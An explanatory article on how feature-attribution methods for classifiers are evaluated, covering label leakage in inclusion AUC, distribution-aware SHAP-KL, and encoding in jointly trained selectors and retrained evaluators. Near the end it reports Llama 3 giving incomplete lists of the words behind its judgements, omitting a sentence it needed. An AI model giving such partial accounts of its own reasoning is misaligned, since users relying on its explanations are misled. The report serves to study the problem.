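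First, SHAP-KL selects features that reproduce the prediction from the full input. If that prediction is poor, SHAP-KL will tend to reproduce it, and its curve will stay near the line. It could therefore miss subsets on which the evaluator does better without leakage, and its small excess would underestimate how much other methods could reduce the error.

Second, a method that uses the label can exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the evaluator wrongly treats the word "Tuesday" as a sign of readmission. SHAP-S ranks features using a model trained in the same way, which may have learned the same mistake. SHAP-S could then rank "Tuesday" high for readmitted patients and low for everyone else. The evaluator's error would raise the score, but only because the method used the outcomes. Subtracting the excess of SHAP-KL does not remove this effect.

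Also, only SHAP-S and FastSHAP have such counterparts. For LIME or Integrated Gradients, the evidence is that their curves behaved similarly. A closer control for any class-dependent method would be to run it twice, once on the true label and once on a label drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities, as in the variation on the counterexample. The two runs would differ only in the method's access to the outcome.

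### Using the line as a warning sign

The full-input line is easy to draw because the inclusion curve already includes the evaluator's score at n = 100. If the curve goes above the line, the method may have used the true label, which is the first thing to check. The inclusion AUC of a method that used the label should not be compared with that of a method that didn't. If the label wasn't used, the excess points to a problem with the evaluator or to chance variation in a small test set.

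The whole curve is more useful than the area under it for checking whether a few features predict the label better than the whole input. The inclusion AUC averages in the low scores from the smallest feature sets, so it can be below the full-input score even when part of the curve is well above it.

A curve below the line does not rule out leakage. Suppose a method in the two-feature example ranks the constant first in a random nine cases out of ten and uses the leaky rule in the rest. With one feature kept, it scores about −0.679. That is below the line at −0.650, but above −0.693, the constant's score without leakage. Leakage raises a curve from wherever it would otherwise be, so a poor attribution can gain a lot from leakage and still stay below the line.

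Similar effects occur in other tests that hide features in order. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) removed pixels from images, starting with the least relevant, and measured how well the original network kept its accuracy. They expected class-specific methods to score higher when explaining the true class than when explaining the predicted one. Their own method's score rose from 54.16 to 55.04 (higher is better), and Grad-CAM's rose from 41.52 to 42.02. LRP, which gives nearly the same map for every class, stayed at 43.49.

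These gains are small, but the two settings differ only for images that the network misclassifies. For the rest, the predicted class is the true class, so the explanations are identical. The effect on misclassified images is therefore larger than the average over all images, and these mistakes may be what someone checking a model most wants to understand.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, report a curve that rises in this way. They joined each test image to a picture of a zebra and used their method to explain the original image's label. The method gives negative scores to regions that support another class, so masking the lowest-scoring parts removed the zebra first. The network then recognized the original object better. Cui and colleagues count this as an advantage over an earlier method, which uses only positive gradients.

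This is fair when the goal is to locate the object, since someone who asks where the dog is does not want to be shown the zebra. But it is a misleading measure of how well the kept region predicts the label, because the picture contains two objects and the method was given the label of the correct one. It is also not a pure case of leakage. The zebra was never the right answer in this test, so a method that always hid zebras could have produced the same rise without using any labels. The network had no chance to learn that rule, and part of the improvement reflects the network's unfamiliarity with the joined pictures.

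## What changes when the predicted class replaces the true label?

Nobody knows the outcome for a patient who is still in hospital, so people who use a model in practice usually ask for evidence for the class it predicts. The model computes that class from the input alone, so by the theorem from the last section, these explanations can no longer predict the true label better, on average, than the full input does.

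This holds only if the cases being explained are test cases held out from training. A model that has memorized its training labels predicts the true label for every training case, so explaining its predicted class would be the same as explaining the true label.

### Overconfidence in individual cases

The theorem limits only the average, so in some cases the kept features can still make the predicted class look likelier than the full input does. Jethani and colleagues prove this with an example with three classes and two binary features, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is 1 in 80% of cases, and x₂ is 1 in 50% of cases. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the label is certain to be class 1. Otherwise, class 1 has a probability of 50%, and the other two classes have 25% each. An accurate model always predicts class 1.

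Their attribution method ranks x₁ first when x₁ is 1, and x₂ first when x₁ is 0:

| x₁, x₂ | Share of cases | Feature ranked first | Probability of class 1 from that feature | Probability of class 1 from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | x₁ | 75% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 40% | x₁ | 75% | 100% |
| 0, 1 | 10% | x₂ | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 0 | 10% | x₂ | 90% | 50% |

With only one feature, the evaluator overestimates the probability of class 1 in the first and last rows, which make up half of all cases. In the last row, it predicts 90% because most cases with x₂ = 0 also have x₁ = 1, and x₁ = 1 makes class 1 certain. But this method ranks x₂ first only when x₁ = 0, so it never shows x₂ alone when x₁ = 1.

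The average log-likelihood is −0.848 with one feature and −0.624 with both. The explanations score lower than the full input, as the theorem requires, but they still exaggerate the prediction half of the time.

Jethani and colleagues describe what this could mean in a hospital. A model predicts that a patient has a 52% risk of death. A clinician starting a shift has no time to read all the notes, and reads only the passages that an attribution method highlighted as evidence for the predicted class, death. The clinician will miss evidence that points towards survival, even if it would have affected the patient's care.

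The distortion can be large. Suppose the notes contain four independent findings, and death and survival are equally likely before anyone reads the notes. One finding multiplies the odds of death by 3 and another by 2. The other two divide the odds by 2.4 and 2.3. All four together give odds of 6/5.52, or a 52% risk of death. The top half of the findings, ranked as evidence for death, gives odds of 6 and an apparent risk of 86%.

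A second patient's notes differ only in that the second finding multiplies the odds by 1.7 instead of 2. The risk of death is 48%, so the predicted class is survival and the top half consists of the other two findings. From those, the risk appears to be 15%. The two patients are almost the same, but the risks estimated from their highlighted passages differ by about 70 percentage points.

### The attribution with the highest inclusion AUC

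For the first patient, one finding that raises the risk and one that lowers it would give a fairer impression. Together, the finding that multiplies the odds by 3 and the one that divides them by 2.4 give a risk of 56%, close to the 52% from the full notes.

The KL divergence puts a number on this closeness. For each class, take the logarithm of its probability given the full input divided by its probability given the kept features. Then average these logarithms, weighting each class by its probability given the full input. The result is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise:

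both findings for death: 0.521 × ln(0.521/0.857) + 0.479 × ln(0.479/0.143) ≈ 0.320

one from each side: 0.521 × ln(0.521/0.556) + 0.479 × ln(0.479/0.444) ≈ 0.002

Jethani and colleagues prove that, among attributions that do not use the true label, the one with the highest inclusion AUC minimizes this divergence, averaged over inputs and over n:

1. The inclusion AUC is the average log-probability of the true label given the top n% of features. Split the average over cases into two parts: first over the labels that can occur with a given input, weighted by their probabilities, and then over inputs. This is possible because the ranking is the same whichever label occurs.
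2. Subtract the log-probability of the label given the full input. No ranking can change this quantity, so the best ranking stays the same.
3. Reverse the sign. The task is now to minimize the average of log p(y | full input) − log p(y | top n%).
4. If the evaluator is optimal, its probabilities are the true ones. The average of that difference over the possible labels is then the KL divergence between the two distributions.

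In symbols, the best attribution is

e* = argmin E[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | topₙ(e(x))) ) ],

where E averages over inputs x and over n from 0 to 100. Equivalently, the inclusion AUC is the full-input log-likelihood minus the average divergence.

In the three-class example, the best ranking puts x₂ first, except when both features are 0, when it puts x₁ first. It scores −0.666 with one feature, which gives an inclusion AUC of −0.645, compared with −0.736 for the overconfident method. It never overstates the probability of class 1, but it understates it in one row, giving 90% instead of 100%.

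Jethani and colleagues call a method distribution-aware if it does not depend on any one class and favours explanations that keep the distribution over all classes close to the one given the full input. The best attribution is of this kind, but only because the score uses the true label. *OrdShap* (2025), which studies the importance of feature positions in sequences, instead measures how often the prediction from the kept features agrees with the model's original prediction. (It abbreviates this score to incAUC and uses "iAUC" for the insertion test.)

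Suppose we treat the predicted class as the correct answer and still score explanations by log-likelihood. The full input completely determines the predicted class, so the target distribution gives that class a probability of 100%. The best explanation is then the one that gives the predicted class the highest probability. For the 52% patient, the two findings that point to death would score higher than the balanced pair.

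The same thing happens in ICECREAM, a method that searches for the smallest set of features that accounts for an outcome. Its formula assumes that fixing every variable leaves only one possible outcome, so it reduces to the log-probability of that outcome. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless describes the method as similar to the distribution-aware ones, because it also uses the distribution of the target. When the paper explains a model that classifies loan applicants as high or low risk, an applicant the model narrowly classifies as high risk counts the same as one it clearly does.

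*xAI-Drop* (2024) keeps the full class distribution. It grades explanations of graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, by the KL divergence between the class probabilities the model gives for the whole graph and those it gives for the explanation alone.

### How SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL approximate it

Searching through every ranking for the best one is impractical because a segment of 128 tokens has more than 10²¹⁵ possible orders. Gradient methods, which train most neural networks, do not work either. A small change in the scores usually leaves the ranking, and so the explanation, unchanged, and the explanation changes abruptly when two features swap places.

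Jethani and colleagues therefore use Shapley values, with a new rule for what a subset of features is worth. In SHAP-S, the value of a subset is the evaluator's probability for one class. In SHAP-KL, it is

v(s) = −KL( q(y | x) ‖ q(y | m(x, s)) ),

where s is the mask, m applies it and q is the prediction of a random-mask evaluator. A subset is worth more when the prediction from it is closer to the prediction from the full input. A feature's score is the average improvement when that feature joins a subset of the others. The idea of using this divergence in Shapley values is older: *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) discusses it as a replacement for the change in a single output.

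SHAP-KL estimates the scores for one input by sampling between 512 and 8,192 masks and computing the value of each. It then uses weighted least squares to find the feature scores whose sums best fit those values. FastSHAP-KL trains a network like FastSHAP's to minimize the same squared error. SHAP-KL took about 106 hours to explain the 2,500 retinal images. FastSHAP-KL took about half a minute, after 49 hours of training.

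Neither method optimizes the inclusion AUC. The inclusion AUC depends only on the nested subsets that a ranking produces, while a Shapley value averages over all subsets of features.

The difference matters when features repeat each other. Suppose a note mentions heart failure twice and also says that the patient lives alone. Either mention of heart failure reduces the divergence by 0.20, and including both reduces it no further. "Lives alone" always reduces it by 0.15, and all three features together bring it to zero. SHAP-KL divides the credit for heart failure between the two mentions, so each scores 0.10 and "lives alone" ranks first with 0.15.

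| Ranking | Divergence with one feature | With two | With three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL: lives alone, heart failure, heart failure | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Best: heart failure, lives alone, heart failure | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |

Jethani and colleagues suggest that advances in discrete optimization might let future methods target the score more directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show one way to do this for the related insertion and deletion tests. They add random noise to the feature scores before ranking them, and replace the sharp cut-off between kept and hidden features with a smooth one when they compute gradients. They also randomly vary the number of kept features during training, so the network learns to do well along the whole curve.

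Ra-NEM, the method from Møller and colleagues, had the highest average score of nine methods on four image classifiers, although it came fifth on one of them. Its training target is the original model's probability for the predicted class, so training does not reward including evidence for other classes. The same technique could presumably minimize the KL divergence instead, which would come closer to maximizing the inclusion AUC. Their comparison did not include SHAP-KL.

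### Ten methods compared

Jethani and colleagues compared three distribution-aware methods with seven class-dependent ones, which this time explained the predicted class. The third distribution-aware method, REAL-X, learns to select a small subset of features. The table gives the inclusion AUCs with 95% confidence intervals (higher is better).

| Method | Heart signals (ECG) | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
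|---|---|---|---|
| **Distribution-aware** | | | |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 (−0.081 to −0.071) | −1.400 (−1.419 to −1.386) | −0.634 (−0.638 to −0.631) |
| REAL-X | −0.068 (−0.075 to −0.064) | −1.879 (−1.897 to −1.855) | – |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 (−0.080 to −0.066) | −1.596 (−1.619 to −1.578) | −0.618 (−0.623 to −0.613) |
| **Class-dependent** | | | |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 (−0.097 to −0.082) | −1.851 (−1.879 to −1.825) | −0.627 (−0.632 to −0.623) |
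| Grad-CAM | −0.069 (−0.076 to −0.064) | −1.988 (−2.018 to −1.962) | – |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 (−0.141 to −0.117) | −1.443 (−1.461 to −1.422) | −0.635 (−0.638 to −0.632) |
| LIME | −0.095 (−0.103 to −0.087) | −1.594 (−1.609 to −1.571) | −0.614 (−0.620 to −0.609) |
| SHAP | −0.097 (−0.106 to −0.089) | −1.598 (−1.612 to −1.565) | −0.615 (−0.621 to −0.608) |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 (−0.105 to −0.085) | −1.623 (−1.650 to −1.597) | −0.614 (−0.618 to −0.607) |
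| SmoothGrad | −0.130 (−0.143 to −0.120) | −1.718 (−1.742 to −1.695) | −0.634 (−0.637 to −0.631) |

REAL-X has no score for the notes because its training failed there with all five settings that the researchers tried.

A distribution-aware method came first on two of the three tasks, but only one of those wins is clear. On the heart signals, REAL-X scored −0.068 and Grad-CAM −0.069, with almost identical intervals. On the retinal images, FastSHAP-KL scored −1.400 and Integrated Gradients −1.443, and the intervals do not overlap. On the notes, LIME and SHAP-S tied for first at −0.614, but their intervals overlap with that of SHAP-KL, at −0.618. Overlap does not prove that two methods are equally good, because all the methods explained the same test cases and comparing them case by case could reveal smaller differences.

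The type of method is also a poor predictor of its score on a particular task. REAL-X ranks first and Grad-CAM second on the heart signals, but they rank second from last and last on the retinal images.

Comparing SHAP-KL with SHAP-S and FastSHAP-KL with FastSHAP is more informative, because the methods in each pair differ mainly in how they value a subset. In both pairs, the distribution-aware version scored higher on the heart signals and the retinal images but lower on the notes, by 0.004 and 0.007. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S −1.461, which correspond to typical probabilities for the true label of about 36% and 23%.

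These results favour distribution-aware methods overall, with some reservations. Among the clinical tasks, the gap between FastSHAP-KL and FastSHAP is largest on the retinal images, where the evaluator may have learned the wrong class proportions. If so, staying close to its full-input prediction is not necessarily the best way to predict the label. Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods over explanations of the true label, but say it is unclear whether to prefer them to explanations of the predicted class.

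### When the question is about one class

Users of a class-dependent method can guard against overconfidence by also looking at the explanations for all the other classes. For the retinal images, this means comparing five maps per photograph, which Jethani and colleagues suspect is too much to expect. Explaining one class against the rest also loses information contained in the full distribution, as *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) points out.

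A distribution-aware method produces only one set of scores, but they do not show which class a feature supports. In "pt denies chest pain", a high SHAP-KL score for "denies" would mean that the word brings the prediction closer to the one from the full note. The user would still have to work out whether the word raises or lowers the risk.

Sometimes that direction is what the user needs. For example, a chemist who wants to stop bacterial growth can use one-sided evidence to design better molecules.

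The inclusion AUC is a poor test of such explanations. Suppose a model gives a molecule a 10% chance of stopping growth, but a 40% chance when given only the molecule's most promising parts. If the molecule does not stop growth, the log-likelihood falls from ln 0.9 = −0.105 with the full input to ln 0.6 = −0.511 with those parts. The explanation then scores lower because it found the parts that the chemist asked about.

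## How can the choice of features give away the answer?

Puli and colleagues imagine a method that explains diagnoses of bacterial pneumonia and the common cold. If the patient's full record makes pneumonia likely, the method selects height as the explanation, and otherwise it selects hair colour. Neither feature has anything to do with either disease. But anyone who knows the rule can diagnose patients as accurately from the explanation as from the whole record, because selecting height indicates pneumonia and selecting hair colour indicates a cold, whatever the patient's actual height or hair colour.

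This is encoding, in which the choice of features carries more information about the label than their values do. Unlike label leakage, encoding doesn't require the true diagnosis, because the method computes the answer from the input. By the data processing inequality, encoding alone therefore cannot raise a curve above the full-input line.

### Training a selector and a predictor together

A training procedure can arrive at something like the height rule, even though nobody would choose that rule on purpose. L2X and INVASE each use two neural networks. A selector takes the full input and selects which features to keep, and a predictor predicts the label from those features. Once trained, the selector explains a new input in a single pass, which is much faster than running LIME or SHAP.

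Both methods train the two networks together. In general form, the training maximizes

E[ log q( y | m(x, s) ) − λR(s) ],

where s is the selector's mask, m applies it, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the label y. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of kept features, and λ sets its weight. L2X has no such penalty and keeps a fixed number of features instead.

The predictor is trained on the selector's masks, so it can learn which label each mask stands for. The selector can then classify the case itself and pass the result to the predictor through the mask. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, this strategy is optimal under the penalty and keeps at most one feature per case.

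The proof is a counting argument. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes, and each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The selector can therefore assign a different pixel position to each digit, and the predictor only has to learn which digit each of the ten positions stands for. Keeping more pixels would increase the penalty without improving the predictions.

The same trick works when the label is uncertain, because different masks can stand for different probabilities. There are 1 + 784 + 306,936 = 307,721 different masks that keep at most two pixels.

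*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X to find the features that share the most information with a model's output. Covert and colleagues point out that this interpretation holds only if the predictor returns the true probability of the label given the selected values. Joint training doesn't encourage this, because the predictor can be more accurate if it also uses the mask. L2X was designed to learn from the outputs of the model it explains, so its mask could come to encode the answer even without training on true labels.

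### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where a model that saw whole images was 97.8% accurate. For each method, they chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of that accuracy. They then gave the selected pixels to a random-mask evaluator. They also built a control, BASE-X, which optimizes its selector in the same way as their own method, REAL-X, but uses joint training.

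| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the random-mask evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. The evaluator, which had not learned which pixel stood for which digit, reached 11.4%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by keeping very few pixels or none.

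The evaluator's errors may account for part of these gaps, since its training masks almost never keep just one pixel. But they can't explain all of L2X's gap, because no single pixel's brightness could distinguish ten digits 96% of the time.

Similar codes occur in text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a positive beer review from which a jointly trained selector kept only a full stop. Full stops don't indicate whether a review is positive. But if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive reviews, the predictor can learn to treat a selected full stop as a positive sign. This rewards the selector for picking them from positive reviews even more often, which turns a chance pattern into a code.

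Liu and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, but they also trained a selector to keep 10% of each review without regard to the label, then trained a predictor on the fragments. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on its training fragments, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. The high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so much of it was probably due to memorization. The experiment shows that a predictor will readily use meaningless patterns, but it does not show that random selection creates a code that works on new data.

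### Training the predictor separately

REAL-X addresses this by training the predictor on random masks, like the random-mask evaluator. The selector learns to keep as few features as possible while still letting this predictor do well. Since the selector's choices don't affect the predictor's training, the predictor can't learn a code in which the choice of features signals the label, and using such a code wouldn't improve the selector's results. Jethani and colleagues found that it made little difference whether they trained the predictor first or alongside the selector.

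REAL-X has an advantage in the MNIST comparison because its predictor and the evaluator are trained in the same way, so its selector is in effect trained for the evaluation. A second experiment included a check that did not depend on the evaluator.

This experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but 54.0% with the random-mask evaluator, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists then looked at 50 test images with the regions selected by each method, in random order. They ranked the methods by whether those regions were enough for a diagnosis, with ties allowed:

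| Method | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

REAL-X came first, or tied for first, on nearly every image. Radiologists can diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, and REAL-X tended to select the margins of the heart. The comparison with BASE-X is the most useful because the two methods differ mainly in how they train the predictor.

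Rankings by people measure how plausible an explanation looks, so they can't show what a particular model used. They are more relevant here because the aim was to explain the data, and a radiologist can judge whether a region contains evidence of the disease. The study was small, with two readers and 50 images, though the differences are large.

### Features that decide which other features matter

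Joint training can also hide a feature that matters in every case. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, images of the heart may best predict the patient's risk of death. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin is a control flow feature, meaning that it determines which other features matter for the label.

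A jointly trained selector can show the heart images for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the rest. The predictor can tell from the mask which group a patient belongs to, so showing troponin as well would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal solution leaves out control flow features, such as troponin, whenever each branch uses a different set of other features.

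They tested this on the three 11-feature artificial datasets that they also used to check the evaluator. The label depends on one group of features when x₁₁ is negative and on another group when it is not, so a complete explanation always includes x₁₁. The table shows how often each method selected it:

| Dataset | REAL-X | BASE-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 35.0% | 41.1% | 24.3% |
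| Second | 100% | 24.5% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
| Third | 100% | 27.2% | 37.6% | 61.5% |

In theory, the jointly trained methods should never select x₁₁. Jethani and colleagues think the exceptions occurred because INVASE was not fully optimized and because L2X selects a fixed number of features, which let it include x₁₁ without penalty.

REAL-X also found more of the relevant features overall, between 93.5% and 98.4%, compared with 75.6% to 86.3% for the other methods. But it selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the first dataset, 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

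*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) repeated the test with similar results. REAL-X always identified x₁₁, while INVASE did so in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. The paper explains why the rates for INVASE and L2X might be close to half. Both methods replace hidden features with zero, so a selector can show x₁₁ when it is negative and hide it when it is positive. The predictor learns that zero means "positive" and loses no accuracy. Each sign occurs half of the time, so the explanation omits x₁₁ half of the time.

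Leaving out x₁₁ accounted for almost all the relevant features that INVASE missed. The method found 83% to 90% of the relevant features on the three datasets, and Ellinson and colleagues calculate that it would have found more than 99% if it had always included x₁₁.

Their own method, Hide&Seek, keeps joint training but replaces hidden values with random draws from the data, which makes it harder for the predictor to detect which values are hidden. It also identified x₁₁ in 100% of cases in the median run, and took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X. In theory, the protection is complete only if the replacements are drawn to fit the kept values. Hide&Seek draws each feature independently, so a predictor could still learn to detect unlikely combinations, although the experiments showed no sign of this.

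Ellinson and colleagues also point to a weakness of REAL-X. Its predictor must work with every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. On credit card data with strongly correlated features and artificial labels, REAL-X found only 48% to 79% of the relevant features in five of the six settings.

### A definition of encoding

These examples have a common structure, which Puli and colleagues turn into a definition. Let v be a set of features, xᵥ their values, and Eᵥ an indicator that equals 1 when the method selects exactly that set. A method encodes if, for explanations that occur with more than zero probability,

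q( y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1 ) ≠ q( y | xᵥ = a ).

In other words, even when we know the kept values, the label still depends on the fact that the method selected those features.

Suppose half of all patients who are 170 cm tall have pneumonia and the other half have a cold, but among those for whom the method selects height, far more than half have pneumonia. All of these patients are the same height, so the extra information about the diagnosis must come from the selection.

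Puli and colleagues show that encoding requires two things. The kept values must leave some doubt about whether the method would select those features, and the selection must change the probability of the label.

A method that always shows height fails the first condition. A method that flips a coin to choose between height and hair colour fails the second, because the coin is unrelated to the disease. Neither method encodes, but both give useless explanations. Avoiding encoding only guarantees that everything an explanation reveals about the label comes from the values it shows.

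### Three ways to encode

In **position-based encoding**, the location of the selected feature stands for the answer. A method might show one background pixel in the corner of a photograph if the animal is a dog, and the pixel next to it if the animal is a cat. The rule about height and hair colour and the MNIST code both work this way.

In **prediction-based encoding**, the method first predicts the answer and then shows whatever feature best supports it. Puli and colleagues use the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A method might use the whole review to predict that it is negative, then select "terrible" because that word is usually a stronger sign of a bad review than "not great". But here "terrible" describes the day, and someone who had a terrible day could still have enjoyed the movie, so the word alone leaves some doubt. If the method shows "terrible" only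 for reviews it has already classified as negative, the selection removes that doubt.

Explanations of the predicted class can also encode the prediction this way. If a method highlights only evidence for the class the model predicts, highlights that all point to death reveal that the model predicted death.

In **marginal encoding**, the method uses a control flow feature to decide which features to show but does not show that control flow feature. For example, it might select heart images or a chest X-ray according to a troponin result that it does not show. This kind of encoding is harder to notice because the features shown are relevant.

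### What goes wrong when the control flow feature is hidden

Puli and colleagues illustrate marginal encoding with three bits, a, b and c, each a fair coin flip. The binary label y equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and it always hides c.

Suppose the explanation shows a = 1. The value alone supports only a 70% probability that y is 1, because half of the time y depends on b instead:

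P(y = 1 | a = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

But someone who knows the selection rule can infer from the appearance of a that c is 1:

P(y = 1 | a = 1, a selected) = 0.9

The other 20 percentage points come from c, which the explanation doesn't show.

When a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the explanation shows a = 1, and y is probably 1. If c changes to 0, the explanation shows b = 0 instead, and y is probably 0. The values of a and b are the same in both cases. The explanation and the likely label change only because c does, and neither explanation shows c.

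The user might also wrongly conclude that c is irrelevant, since it never appears in an explanation. Checking c by itself would seem to confirm this, because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of c. But if the user stopped recording c, the best predictions from a and b would be right only 70% of the time, down from 90%. In the hospital example, this would be like giving up the troponin test because only the scans appeared in the explanations.

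Showing c together with the relevant bit solves the problem. The displayed values then justify the full 90%, and the user can see why a matters in one case and b in another.

A limit on the size of explanations can rule out this solution. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on a version of the problem with two extra noise bits and let it keep only one feature. It showed the relevant bit and hid c on at least 80% of inputs. They also built images from two animal pictures and a colour that determined which picture supplied the label. When REAL-X could keep only one of four patches, it showed the relevant animal and hid the colour in every image.

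This is consistent with its perfect record on x₁₁, because in those tests it could keep as many features as it needed. With only one feature, the relevant picture is more useful than the colour, even to a predictor that can't read the mask. Training the predictor separately prevents a private code, but a very short explanation may still omit the control flow feature.

Encoding can also occur without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short movie reviews and list the words behind each judgement. They told it to include all the words it had looked at, but also to give as few words as possible. Each review described the reviewer's day with one adjective and the movie with another, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". On more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the movie but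 left out the closing sentence, which was needed to tell which adjective applied. The pressure to be brief may have contributed here too.

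## Does retraining a model on the masked inputs make the score fair?

Masked inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on complete ones, so a fall in accuracy after masking is weak evidence that the hidden features mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost evidence.

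### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier on the original images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Choose a percentage t, and replace the highest-scoring t% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
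5. Train five such classifiers and average their accuracies, then repeat for other values of t.

An attribution scores better if accuracy falls more steeply. In the opposite test, keep-and-retrain, the second step replaces everything except the top t%, and a smaller fall is better. This produces an inclusion curve that uses accuracy instead of log-likelihood and new evaluators for every method and every point on the curve. It requires a lot of training. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three image collections, at five percentages and in both directions, which produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

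They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

On the photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive signals back through the network) did worse than a random ranking at every percentage. SmoothGrad did no better, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Keep-and-retrain hardly separated the methods, and Hooker and colleagues judged it a poor way to tell them apart.

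They also acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains. Redundant features are a problem for ROAR, as they are for comprehensiveness, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

### What the new model can learn from the mask

Retraining brings the masked inputs into the training distribution, but it also lets the new model learn which masks go with which class. The predictors in L2X and INVASE learned to infer the class from their selectors' masks in the same way.

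Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how this affects the score. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. The information about C in the image and the mask together is the same whichever of the two we count first:

I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

Moving one term to the other side gives their decomposition:

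I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained model can find in the altered image. It limits the model's accuracy: with two equally common classes, half a bit of information puts the best possible accuracy between 75% and 89%. (One bit is the information in a fair coin flip.)

The first term on the right is the feature information, which is what the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the mask information, which the mask carries by itself. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If hidden pixels show up as grey patches, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

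Their example is a task with two classes, in which an object is on either the left or the right of the image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR removes it. Suppose the background contains no clue to the class and the two sides are equally common:

| How the gap looks | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Total in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grey patch | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
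| Indistinguishable from background | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The new model can still classify every image correctly from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy doesn't fall and a correct attribution gets the worst possible ROAR score.

In keep-and-retrain, the same leak raises the score. Rong and colleagues imagine an attribution that hides pixels starting from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The retrained model can infer the class from the mask, so the attribution gets a perfect score whatever the remaining pixels show. Retraining on these masks lets the evaluator learn this position-based encoding, which an evaluator trained on random masks does not learn.

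To test how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the masks that eight attribution methods produced for CIFAR-10 images. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against about 85% for a network given the full images. A second small network could identify the filled pixels with almost no errors, so the mitigator was close to zero.

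The leak can also explain why the two tests disagree. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last in remove-and-retrain and first in keep-and-retrain. A mask that reveals the class would have this effect, because it keeps accuracy high in both tests, and high accuracy counts against an explanation in remove-and-retrain but in its favor in keep-and-retrain.

### Hiding the mask instead of retraining

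Rong and colleagues address this problem by filling the gaps so that they are hard to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values become unknowns in a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. The method then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognize filled pixels by their exact fit with their neighbours.

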